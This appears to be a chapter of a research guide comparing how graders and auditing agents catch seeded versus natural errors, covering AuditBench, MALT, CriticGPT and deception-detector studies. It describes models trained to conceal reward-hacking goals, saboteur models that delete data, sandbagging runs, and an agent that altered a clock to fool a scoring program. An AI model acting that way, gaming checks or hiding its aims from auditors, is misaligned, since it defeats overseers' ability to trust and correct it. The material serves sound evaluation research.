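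If the runs were independent, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But ten of the 13 involved orders that the shop had already refunded, so those ten may be repeats of a single mistake. The same model was also both agent and judge, which may have kept it from catching the kinds of errors it tends to make.

The gap was wider still for calculation slips in engineering problems. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had 15 experts label every step of 300 AI-written solutions, with three experts per solution. They also planted one error in each of 120 sound solutions. In 60, they changed one digit of a displayed value. In the other 60, they misstated a rule but left every number right, for example by giving a channel's hydraulic radius as P/A and then correctly dividing A by P. A judge got credit only if it flagged the altered step and accepted the original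 version of that step.

Four judges each caught between 72% and 87% of the 60 changed digits, but only between 13% and 37% of the misstated rules.

One of these judges, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, also checked the 300 unaltered solutions, after a program had recalculated the displayed arithmetic. In the solutions with a correct final answer, the experts had marked 178 steps as wrong, 175 of which were calculation slips. The program and the judge together found 36% of the wrong steps, or about 64, but the judge found only 7 of these. The program must have missed roughly 120 wrong steps, so the judge caught about 6% of those, compared with 72% of the changed digits.

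The comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage, because the program had already removed the errors that were easiest to verify, and most of the remaining ones left the final answer correct. The judge also had to check a whole solution at once, rather than one step as in the planted test. Still, the result fits what Gull and colleagues found with another prompt and a panel of three leading models. Excluding solutions by one older model, each panel member accepted 90–97% of the wrong steps it judged.

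Human reviewers may also catch planted errors more reliably than natural ones. Before using their problem templates, Gull and colleagues had three experts in each branch of engineering review them, mixed with 20 planted defects such as a flipped sign or a wrong unit conversion. The experts judged the planted defects correctly in all 60 verdicts. Of the ordinary templates, 22 were rejected by at least one expert, but the experts rejected these in only 43 of 66 verdicts. If all 22 were faulty, an expert caught about 65% of them on average, and the true rate is lower if all three experts missed faults in other templates. Some of the 22 may have been sound, though, so the comparison is rough.

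Natural errors aren't always harder. The table adds the data-system faults and chip-design bugs from the previous section.

| Grader and type of error | Seeded errors caught | Natural errors caught | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, calculation slips | 72% | about 6% | 0.08 |
| Sakana's system, errors in papers (generous matching) | over 70% | 26% | under 0.4 |
| Step-checking judge, early stops | 88% | 46% | 0.52 |
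| Twelve models, bugs in chip designs | 98% | 94% | 0.96 |
| GPT-5, faults in data systems | 43% | 70% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, faults in data systems | 19% | 45% | 2.4 |

The ratios vary too widely to use one study's ratio to correct another grader's score, even without the two data-system rows, which are based on ten incidents.

OpenAI's work on CriticGPT also included code with natural bugs, on which people preferred a model's criticism to a human reviewer's in 63% of cases. That is encouraging, but a preference between two reviews can't be compared with the detection rate for inserted bugs.

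### Why the rates differ

A planted error often conflicts with the unchanged text. When GPT-4.1 rewrites one paragraph of a paper to add an error, the rest of the paper still supports the original claim. A reviewer can notice the conflict by comparing two passages, without knowing which is right. An author who makes a real mistake usually believes it and writes the rest of the paper to fit, so comparing passages often won't reveal it.

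The two faulty versions of `recent_average` differ in the same way. The seeded one adds up the readings in `window` but divides by `n`, a mismatch that a careful reader can see. The version based on a misreading of the request returns `None` for short lists first, so dividing by `n` afterwards is correct. Its code is internally consistent, so a grader can find the fault only by comparing the function with the request.

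Unnatural wording can also make a planted error easier to spot. Teo and colleagues had people rate 50 of their contradictions. The raters found that 34% did not follow smoothly from the neighbouring sentences and that 8% sounded obviously AI-written. With only 50 items, the true share that do not follow smoothly could be anywhere from about 21% to 49%. Some of this awkwardness is unavoidable, since a contradiction would disrupt a passage even if a person wrote it. A tester can check whether awkwardness affects detection by having people rate the seeds and comparing the grader's detection rates on smooth and awkward ones.

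Planted faults also tend to be isolated, while real failures often come in chains, in which a later mistake can hide an earlier one. At the support desk, each planted early stop ended with a message asking the customer to wait, which was a clue that the agent had not finished. In each of the seven natural early stops that the step-checking judge missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order and then sent a reply that read like a resolution. None of the 50 early stops in the test set had this form.

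Editing one step can leave other parts of a run out of date. When Mohammadi's program planted a refund of the wrong amount, it kept the original reply, which stated the authorised amount. A real agent would probably have stated what it actually refunded, as Qwen did in all 20 of its refund replies. The unchanged reply made the planted errors easier to catch for the judge that read the steps, because it gave that judge an extra clue that live work would not provide. It also made them harder to catch for a judge that reads only the reply, because it removed any trace of the fault.

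A planted error can be easier to notice than a natural one, even when the two match digit for digit. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach three small models to catch mistakes in their own working. The models multiplied four-digit numbers and solved small Sudoku puzzles. A program inserted one to four wrong steps into a fifth of the training solutions. After each wrong step, it added "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

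The program imitated errors that such models make, such as a missed carry or a wrong digit. To check the imitation, Wu and colleagues took 100 solutions containing a natural multiplication error from each model and had the program generate 10,000 errors for the same step. For each model, the generated errors included exact copies of at least 95% of the natural ones.

The researchers then gave the trained models unfinished solutions that stopped right after an error. Some of the errors came from the program, and others came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

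| Model and task | Recognised planted errors | Recognised natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last row, the model went on to correct 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones.

Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context. A likely explanation is that the program inserted errors at random steps, most of which the model could do correctly, so redoing the step would reveal the mistake. When the model checks a step that it got wrong itself, it may well get it wrong again. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated it.

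These models were tiny, and each was checking errors from a near-copy of itself. A large grader from another company should do better. But AI models make many of the same mistakes, so the transfer ratio will probably be lowest when the grader resembles the model whose work it checks. A team could reduce this problem by planting errors at the steps where that model often fails.

A grader's measured catch rate also depends on how the tester finds natural errors. Suppose half of all natural errors are easy and half are hard, and a grader catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. If users report 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones, four fifths of the reported errors will be easy. The grader will catch 78% of the reported errors, so a test built from user reports overstates its overall catch rate.

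Selection can also make the natural errors harder to catch. The withdrawn papers contained errors that their authors had overlooked until after posting, so these errors were probably harder to notice than those that authors fix in drafts. At the support desk, the rule checker had no rule for two of the six planted fault types, so any natural faults of those types were missing from the 13.

### Whether the better grader stays better

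A team that can't trust the seeded rate may still want to use seeds to choose between graders. Delcourt and colleagues tested whether this works with six judge set-ups for class diagrams, using three models with two prompts each. They seeded defects with 11 rules. A program applied five of the rules by itself, and the other six used a language model to add something that didn't belong, such as a class from another field. A judge got credit if one of its complaints was close enough in meaning to the recorded defect.

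The researchers compared the results with the specialists' verdicts on the 428 complaints that the same set-ups had made about ten undamaged diagrams. The specialists judged 64% of GPT-5.3-codex's complaints valid, against 36% for GPT-5-mini and 32% for a small Gemma model. They accepted 49% of complaints made with the more detailed prompt and 27% of those made with the shorter one. The set-ups that did better on the planted defects were largely the ones whose complaints the specialists accepted more often.

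However, the manual assessment measured whether the judges' complaints were valid, not how many faults they caught. A judge that reports only one of a diagram's ten natural faults, and nothing else, makes no invalid complaints but misses nine faults. The agreement therefore suggests that planted defects identify generally competent judges, but it is weaker evidence that they identify the judges that miss the fewest natural errors.

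Six set-ups are also too few to settle much. Two unrelated measures would disagree on the order of at most two of the 15 pairs about 3% of the time, and at most three about 7% of the time, so only almost perfect agreement would be convincing. Even a correlation of 0.9 across six set-ups has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.99.

These six were not independent either, because they shared three models and two prompts. A measure unrelated to quality would give the same best model and the same best prompt one time in six. The manual order is also uncertain, because an average of about 140 complaints per model is too few to separate GPT-5-mini's 36% from Gemma's 32%.

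Of the four systems, Sakana's came first on the contradictions of main claims and, under both matching rules, on the withdrawn papers. In the support desk test, however, the two judges' ranking reversed between planted faults and the agent's own. Across all six types of planted fault, the step-checking judge flagged 86% of faulty runs and the reply-only judge flagged 61%. On the agent's own 13 faulty runs, the reply-only judge flagged 11 and the step-checking judge flagged 6.

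The reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the rule checker had passed, while the step-checking judge flagged 4. (In all four, the agent had repeated a call, so some of those flags may have been right.) Subtracting these rates from the judges' catch rates leaves 46 percentage points for the reply-only judge and 38 for the step-checking one. With 13 faulty runs, that difference is too small to tell which judge is better. A team could still reasonably choose the step-checking judge for its lower false-alarm rate, but it would have no evidence that this judge catches more of the agent's real faults.

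Results on seeded errors can also guide changes to a grader's set-up. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that checkers caught more planted errors but also raised more false alarms when they read more steps of a plan at once. The catch rate for natural errors also rose, by 10 points in a set of 31 and 7 points in a set of 99, but the intervals for both increases included zero.

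### A local transfer test

Since the ratio varies so much, the code team needs to measure it on its own work:

1. Pick ordinary answers at random and have people read them without seeing any grader's verdict.
2. Certify each flawed answer as carefully as the seeds, and record the kind of error.
3. Run several graders on these answers and on the seeded set, with the same prompt, settings and number of runs, and the same rule for what counts as a catch.
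4. Calculate each grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate on both sets, and its transfer ratio.
5. Compare the order of the graders on the two sets.

Suppose people read 400 ordinary answers and find 64 flawed ones, of which the team's grader flags 32. Its natural sensitivity is 50%, its seeded sensitivity is 80%, and the transfer ratio is 0.50 / 0.80, or about 0.63. If *p* is the sensitivity on *n* natural errors and *q* is the sensitivity on *m* seeds, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio is

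(*p* / *q*) × exp(±1.96 × √[(1 − *p*)/(*np*) + (1 − *q*)/(*mq*)]).

This gives 0.48 to 0.81. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 64 natural errors, so doubling the number of seeds would hardly narrow the interval. Dividing the team's earlier Mills estimate of 100 flawed answers by the ratio gives 160, with a range of about 124 to 207 before allowing for chance in the original estimate.

A grader that flags everything would have a perfect ratio of 1, so the team should also compare the two catch rates after subtracting the false-alarm rate from each. If the grader flags 36 of the 336 sound answers in the sample, its catch rate on ordinary answers is 39 points above its false-alarm rate. The difference was 70 points on the seeds and their clean parents, so the adjusted ratio is 0.56.

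The overall ratio doesn't show whether the seeds cover too few kinds of error or are too unlike real errors. Suppose 24 of the 64 natural errors belong to the six kinds that the team seeded. The grader flags 18 of those 24 (75%), close to its 80% on the seeds, but only 14 of the other 40 (35%). In this case, the seeds are realistic enough but cover too few kinds of error. If the grader had flagged only half of the 24, the team would need to make its existing seeds more like real errors.

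The team could read fewer than 400 new answers. It has already read all 170 flagged answers among its 1,000 and confirmed that 80 are flawed, so it could read a random 200 of the 830 accepted ones. If 19 of those are flawed, the grader missed about 79 in total, and its natural sensitivity is again about 50%. The interval is roughly 40% to 62%, slightly narrower than the 37% to 63% from the sample of 400, with half as many new answers to read. Testing several graders this way requires reading every answer that at least one grader flagged, plus a random sample of those that all the graders accepted.

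The ranks might come out like this for five graders:

| Grader | Caught of 150 seeds | Caught of 64 natural errors | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 (80%) | 32 (50%) | 0.63 |
| B | 111 (74%) | 34 (53%) | 0.72 |
| C | 105 (70%) | 26 (41%) | 0.58 |
| D | 91 (61%) | 23 (36%) | 0.59 |
| E | 78 (52%) | 15 (23%) | 0.45 |

Only one of the ten pairs of graders changes order between the seeded and natural errors. Two unrelated measures would agree this well about 4% of the time, so the seeded errors are probably a fair guide to which of these graders are strong and which are weak. They don't show whether A or B is better, and neither do the natural errors, where B leads by only two answers. The team could look at the natural errors that only one of the two caught. If A alone caught 9 and B alone caught 11, there is no reason to prefer either, and the team can choose by cost or false alarms.

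The graders should differ as much as the ones the team might choose between. Five versions of one prompt may have nearly the same sensitivity, and their ranking would then be mostly due to chance.

The team should repeat the test when it changes the grader or when a new model starts writing the answers. Suppose an update to grader A catches 135 of the 150 seeds, or 90%. At the old ratio, it would catch about 56% of natural errors. Checking this on the 64 natural errors takes little work, since people have already certified them. If the grader still catches 32, the ratio has fallen from 0.63 to 0.56, and the update has raised the seeded score with no visible gain on natural errors.

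## Planting behaviours in whole models to test automated auditors

The code team's grader reads one answer at a time, so it can't detect a habit that shows only across many answers. Suppose the model that writes the answers recommends one company's paid library slightly more often than users' requests justify. Each answer could be acceptable by itself. To find the habit, someone has to question the model in many situations and perhaps examine its internals. Some developers now give this job to an auditing agent, an AI system that investigates another model and reports any bad tendencies.

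To test an auditing agent, researchers have to put the known error into the model itself. They train a behaviour or hidden goal into an ordinary model, record what they planted, and see whether the agent finds it. The altered model, often called a model organism, corresponds to a seeded answer, and the ordinary model corresponds to the original answer before the error was added.

### The hidden-objective game

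In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues set up such a test for human auditors. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and to conceal this aim. Teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found it.

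People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that played it using chat, a search tool for the training data, and tools for reading the model's internal state. The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. At a 13% success rate, ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time, so the combining agent also has to recognise the right finding among the wrong ones.

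Of the two other agents, one received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The other agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours (95% interval 35% to 93%), but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

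Anthropic concedes that it developed the first agent on the same game it used for testing, so the agent may do worse elsewhere. Searching the training data was also important to winning, and an outside auditor might not have that data.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench uses 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues started with Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, appear only in certain situations.

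The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictitious AI called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They then told the model it was PRISM-4.

Many of these models readily described their planted behaviour when asked, which made them too easy to audit. The researchers collected these admissions, had another model rewrite them to remove the revealing parts, and trained the target models on the rewritten replies. A stronger version of this concealment training, called KTO, also used the original admissions as examples of what not to write. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models. All of them still showed their planted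 behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten predictions, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It audited each target 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
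| Target continues raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Target continues a reply that someone else began, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

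The three best tools make the target produce text outside its usual role as an assistant. For example, the auditor had the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers write the user's side of a conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and found the favouritism. Without a helper, the auditor made poor use of these tools. It never tried raw text in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available.

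Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor pursued these false leads.

Success also depended on the behaviour. In the table, each target accounts for 16 audits.

| Planted behaviour | Chat only | With an extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information that might help users harm animals | 60 of 64 | Petri summaries: 37 of 64 |
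| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | Petri summaries: 41 of 64 |
| Scepticism about AI regulation (one target) | 1 of 16 | Reading internal features: 8 of 16; activation oracle: 14 of 16; raw text with a helper: 15 of 16 |
| Only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers (two targets) | Rarely | Writing the user's messages with a helper: 15 of 16 and 14 of 16 |

(An activation oracle is a model trained to describe another model's internal state in words.)

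The auditor sometimes failed even when its tools produced the right evidence. For example, one model wrote programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. A tool that reads internal features pointed to competitive programming and its input and output formats, but the auditor asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, ProReviewer recorded some errors in its log but left them out of its final reviews.

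The way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the auditor's tools. For models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits on average across the tools, and in 86.6% with the best tool. For models trained on demonstrations with KTO, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tester who used only one of these groups could therefore reach almost opposite conclusions about the same tool, depending on which group they chose.

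Some of that difference may come from how the tools were developed. Sheshadri and colleagues built them using 12 of the 56 models, all with the weaker concealment training, so the tools may suit those models best. The model that was sceptical about regulation was one of the 12. The audits also cover only 14 behaviours, and another 14 could give quite a different average.

### Auditing models with nothing planted

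AuditBench plants a behaviour in every target and does not penalise wrong predictions. An auditor that always included flattery among its ten predictions would succeed with every flattering model, even if it had detected nothing. To correct for this, a tester could run the same audits on the clean parent model and count how often the ten predictions include flattery.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. To make the training examples, they told a model to commit sabotage, recorded its responses, and removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning. They also included two clean models with no sabotage training, one of which was the parent of all three saboteurs.

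An auditing agent tested all five models with the settings Anthropic uses before releasing a model. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which someone guessing at random would do one time in 32. The result is encouraging, but it is consistent with a sensitivity from 29% to 100% and a false-alarm rate from 0% to 84%.

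The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

The choice of clean model also affected the result. Even the two models without sabotage training had worse behaviour scores than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 that customers used. If the researchers had compared the saboteurs with that released model, the scores alone would have exposed all three, but partly because of side effects of their other training. Treutlein and colleagues also did not try to train the saboteurs to hide, so the audit provides little evidence about models that do hide.

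The code team could use the same method for the paid library by training one copy of its model to favour the library and another on similar conversations without the preference. If an auditor reported the preference in 12 of 20 audits of the first copy and 5 of 20 audits of the second, paired discrimination would be 60% − 25%, or 35 percentage points. This result would apply only to this preference, planted in this way.

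### Traces of narrow training

Planting a behaviour usually means training a model on many texts about one subject. This can leave a trace that an auditor can find without ever seeing the behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such traces in 33 models like this:

1. Run the model on 10,000 unrelated web texts, before and after the extra training.
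2. Record its activations, the numbers that make up its internal state, halfway through the network for the first five tokens of each text.
3. Subtract the "before" numbers from the "after" numbers and average the differences over all the texts.
4. Translate the average difference into words, or add it to the model's internal state and see what the model writes.

One model had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Its average difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference to the model's state and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cosy cat coffee.

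An auditing agent with these results identified the broad aim of the training for 30 of the 33 models (91%), and for 82% without asking the models any questions. The best agent limited to chat identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace, so the method would probably do much worse on an unwanted behaviour that arose during broad training. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces left by single-subject training to overfitting. When all the training texts share a subject, a model can predict them better by always favouring that subject. Removing this constant bias made the models worse at predicting the training texts and, in two of three models, better at predicting ordinary text.

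Mixing ordinary web text into the training data removed most of the trace. When web text made up half the data, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means identifying the general topic. But mixing can weaken what researchers want to plant. In one small Llama model, adding a tenth as much web text removed the trace but also reduced the model's acceptance of the planted false facts. Mixing may be one reason the AuditBench models trained on demonstrations were harder to audit, since half their training conversations were ordinary.

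### More realistic planting

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that what interpretability tools can find depends strongly on how researchers trained the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose three checks on a model with a planted behaviour. It should show the behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise, it should be as capable as its parent model, and its reasoning and internal state should look like its parent's on unrelated tasks.

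Many existing models fail these checks. One published set contains models trained to answer only yes or no, using a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. In a sample of 80, the score for ordinary conversation had fallen to 86% of the parent model's, and the score for natural-looking reasoning to 47%. Wang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by retraining the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called DPO. In the models whose general abilities improved most, the hidden rule also tended to become easier to recover with the logit lens, a tool that turns a model's intermediate states into words. Planting a behaviour crudely can therefore make it either easier or harder to find.

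The researchers also planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 versions of the model. Internal states revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational quality. Testers therefore can't assume that a more realistic model will be harder to audit, or apply one correction to all planted behaviours.

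Wang and colleagues disagree with Minder and colleagues about mixing in other data. When Wang and colleagues added general chat data, the models' reasoning became less like the parent's in all six comparisons. There was also almost no internal trace to remove. But they mixed chat data into varied medical questions, whereas Minder and colleagues mixed web text into documents on a single subject, so both could be right about their own models. A tester can measure the trace first and add other data only if there is one.

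Their preferred remedy is to move the trained model part of the way back towards its parent:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × parent's weights + *q* × trained weights.

In one model that recommended aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias was about as frequent at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, but at 0.6 and below it became too rare for the researchers' purposes. Lowering *q*, which moves the model towards its parent, also restored medical accuracy and made the model's reasoning look more natural.

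These checks measure how closely a model with a planted bias resembles its parent. They don't compare it with a model that acquired the same bias naturally, which might also differ from its parent in several ways. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are only proxies for realism and that researchers could over-optimise for them.

### Prompted and natural misbehaviour

Researchers can prompt a model to misbehave instead of training it to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built *MALT* (2025) to test monitors, which are models that read records of AI agents' work and flag misbehaviour. The dataset contains 10,919 such records from software and research tasks, including both prompted and natural misbehaviour.

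The natural cases include 103 runs with reward hacking. The prompted cases are 1,505 runs in which METR told a model to sandbag (underperform on purpose) or do something similar. The models' reasoning often mentioned these instructions, which would have revealed the answer, so METR had another model change phrases such as "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". The same model edited the reasoning from all the runs, so that signs of editing wouldn't identify the prompted ones.

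At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The two groups contain different behaviours, so this gap doesn't show that natural misbehaviour is easier to catch. METR searched its existing runs for natural sandbagging but found no severe cases, and it had little success prompting models to hack rewards. The set therefore can't be used to calculate a transfer ratio for either behaviour.

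The natural cases may also be the easier ones, since METR found them through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification. Yet monitors missed some that were obvious to a person. In one task, an agent that had to make a program run faster changed the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor gave this run 0 out of 10 for cheating and praised its valid improvements.

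A transfer ratio would be even harder to measure for whole models. Anthropic's conversation agent found natural behaviours in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what the company called "spiritual bliss", but nobody knows how many other tendencies it missed. The code team can have people count the flawed answers in a random sample, but there is no comparable way to randomly sample a model's bad tendencies.

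### What the planted label means

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack trustworthy labels for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. The same false statement can have several explanations.

A model that seems to be deceiving someone could be showing a trained reflex. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but it may have learned only to respond to the name, without aiming to change what Alice believes. The model could also be writing fiction. When a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a guard hiding a security breach from the President, it assured him that the documents were safe, but it also described its own posture and expression, as a story would. Or the prompt could have changed what the model treats as true.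 After being told that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept saying so and was hard to persuade otherwise.

A detector of deceptive intent should perhaps ignore all three cases, even if the answer key labels them as deception.

Training a model on examples of deception doesn't guarantee that it is deceptive, because the training changes what the model does and not necessarily what it believes. Researchers can instead train a model on documents containing a false claim, but they then have to use the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model to check whether it believes the claim. Training the model to conceal the belief makes this check harder, because asking the model will no longer confirm it.

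Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem. A tester could label a run as deceptive only when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. They accept this for current models, but a detector that only recognised such statements would get a perfect score and miss any deception that the model didn't write down. A tester could also use agents carrying out tasks, whose actions may contradict what they say, although those actions can have innocent explanations. A third option is to plant beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model trained to hide its belief that the user is a woman may still reveal it through the advice it gives.

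The objection is weaker for most AuditBench labels because they describe what the model does. Researchers can count how often a model flatters users without knowing why. But in one label, the model "secretly wants" users to become attached to it. The researchers can use their test scenarios to show that the model steers conversations towards emotional attachment, so the tester should record that behaviour as the known answer and leave out the motive.

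## Estimating sensitivity to kinds of error that were not seeded

A set of seeds can be much less varied than its size suggests, even within one kind of error. At the simulated support desk, 50 of the faults that Mohammadi planted were invented promises, and the step-checking judge caught 9 of them (18%). But the planting program chose from only four sentences. The judge caught the one that offered a 10-euro voucher as an apology all 8 times it appeared. The other three, about a replacement on its way, a cancelled subscription and a courier, appeared 42 times in total, and the judge caught only one of those appearances.

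The 18% therefore mostly reflects how often the program picked the voucher. The judge would have caught about 27% if all four sentences had been equally common, and about 2% without the voucher. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented promise in its written reasoning and accepted it.

Survey statisticians have a formula for samples made up of near-repeats:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

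where *n* is the number of seeds, *m* is the average number that share a wording, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between wordings. Here *n* is 50, *m* is 12.5 and *ρ* is roughly 0.87, so the effective size is about 4.5. Fifty seeds were in effect four. If the judge reliably catches one wording in four, the 95% interval for the share of all invented promises that it would catch runs from under 1% to 81%.

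The code team has the same problem with kinds of error. Its 150 seeds come from 150 different functions but belong to only six kinds, so the team has a sample of six for estimating how the grader will do on a kind that nobody seeded.

### Tuning a grader on its own test

Suppose the team sees that its grader misses deleted checks and adds a line to the prompt telling the grader to look for them. The grader may well improve, but its new score is less informative about kinds of error that the prompt doesn't mention.

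Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that scored the quality of code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 of them, the judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of those 15. With the same prompt, it matched on 51.9% of all 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39. Some of that drop may come from the labels, since engineers scored the 15 and another model scored the 39.

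Wahi also added rules for two defects that the judge had treated too leniently, memory leaks in servers and subscriptions left open in user interfaces. Neither rule raised overall agreement above the original 25 of 54. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, a change not aimed at any particular defect, raised agreement from 23 to 28. The test covered only five directories, but the result is a reason to try general changes before adding a rule for every miss.

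Whether tuning on planted defects helps with natural ones may depend on where the planted ones come from. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mubric*, tested a system that tunes a rubric automatically:

1. A model compares 1,000 real pairs of better and worse answers and turns the recurring faults into 201 rules for planting defects.
2. For a new task, one model writes a rubric and another writes a good answer. The rules that suit the task then produce damaged copies of that answer.
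3. The judge scores the good answer and the damaged copies. It has missed a defect if the total falls by less than 8 points out of 100 and no single item falls by 2 points out of 4.
4. A model revises the rubric to cover the missed defects.
5. The judge scores the same damaged copies again, and the system keeps the revision only if it penalises the defects better.

Some revisions would clearly apply to other errors. After the judge missed a tahini recipe's false claim that toasting removes the oil from sesame seeds, the rubric gained an item against false claims about ingredients and methods. Other revisions closely match the planted defect. One defect sent users of a web form back to the empty form instead of the results page, and the revised item requires the results page "rather than returning the user to the input form".

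Retesting on the same defects can't distinguish these two cases. Yang and colleagues therefore also used the rubrics to pick the better of two real answers on 703 other tasks. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge:

| Rubric | Better answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Original | 47.9% |
| Revised without planted defects | 45.4% |
| Revised using defects that a model invented for the task | 44.2% |
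| Revised using the 201 rules from real answers | 51.8% |

(Scores below 50% are presumably possible because a tie counts as a failure.)

Tuning on defects from real answers helped, but tuning on invented ones made the rubric worse. Yet the system accepts only revisions that do better on the planted defects, so both sets of rubrics should have looked like improvements. The gain was only 27 tasks in 703, with one judge. The test also didn't separate errors covered by the 201 rules from other errors, so it is evidence about natural errors in general, not about new kinds.

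CriticGPT is a more encouraging case. McAleese and colleagues trained it mostly on bugs that contractors had inserted, then compared it with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training on ordinary data. On bugs that people had found in ChatGPT's real answers, CriticGPT missed fewer serious problems and made fewer false or trivial complaints. Training on inserted bugs evidently also helped it with natural ones.

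But CriticGPT also learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It outperformed the production version of ChatGPT by more on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and in its basic form it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues attributed this to CriticGPT's greater caution and smaller training budget. When they had it generate many candidate criticisms and pick among them, favoring longer lists, it did better on both kinds of bug, and 63% of the time contractors preferred its criticisms of natural bugs to ChatGPT's.

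A grader can get better on average at catching natural errors while getting worse at some kinds of them. The comparison also covers only natural bugs that people had already caught.

### Holding out whole kinds of error

The team can hold back some kinds of error, tune the grader on the rest, freeze it, and then test it on the kinds held back.

Published tests of this sort have had mixed results. *AOI* (2026) trained an agent to diagnose faults in cloud systems on 23 tasks and tested it on 63 others, which included 15 types of fault it had never seen. The agent succeeded on 90.9% of the detection tasks, 36 percentage points more than a Claude Sonnet model, but its success at locating faults fell from 22.7% to 18.2%. The detection result suggests that a method of looking for faults can carry over to new ones, though the test was of an agent rather than a grader.

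*hacktrace* (2026) found the opposite with two closely related kinds of error. It trained detectors to recognise code in which a model had successfully cheated on tests. The detectors ranked successful cheating above other code 88–99% of the time, but did so for attempts to cheat only 13–65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained on attempts reached 96% or more. The scores below 50% probably arose because failed attempts counted as honest work in the first training set. A team that holds out a kind of error should therefore remove all its examples from the tuning set rather than leave some in, marked as sound.

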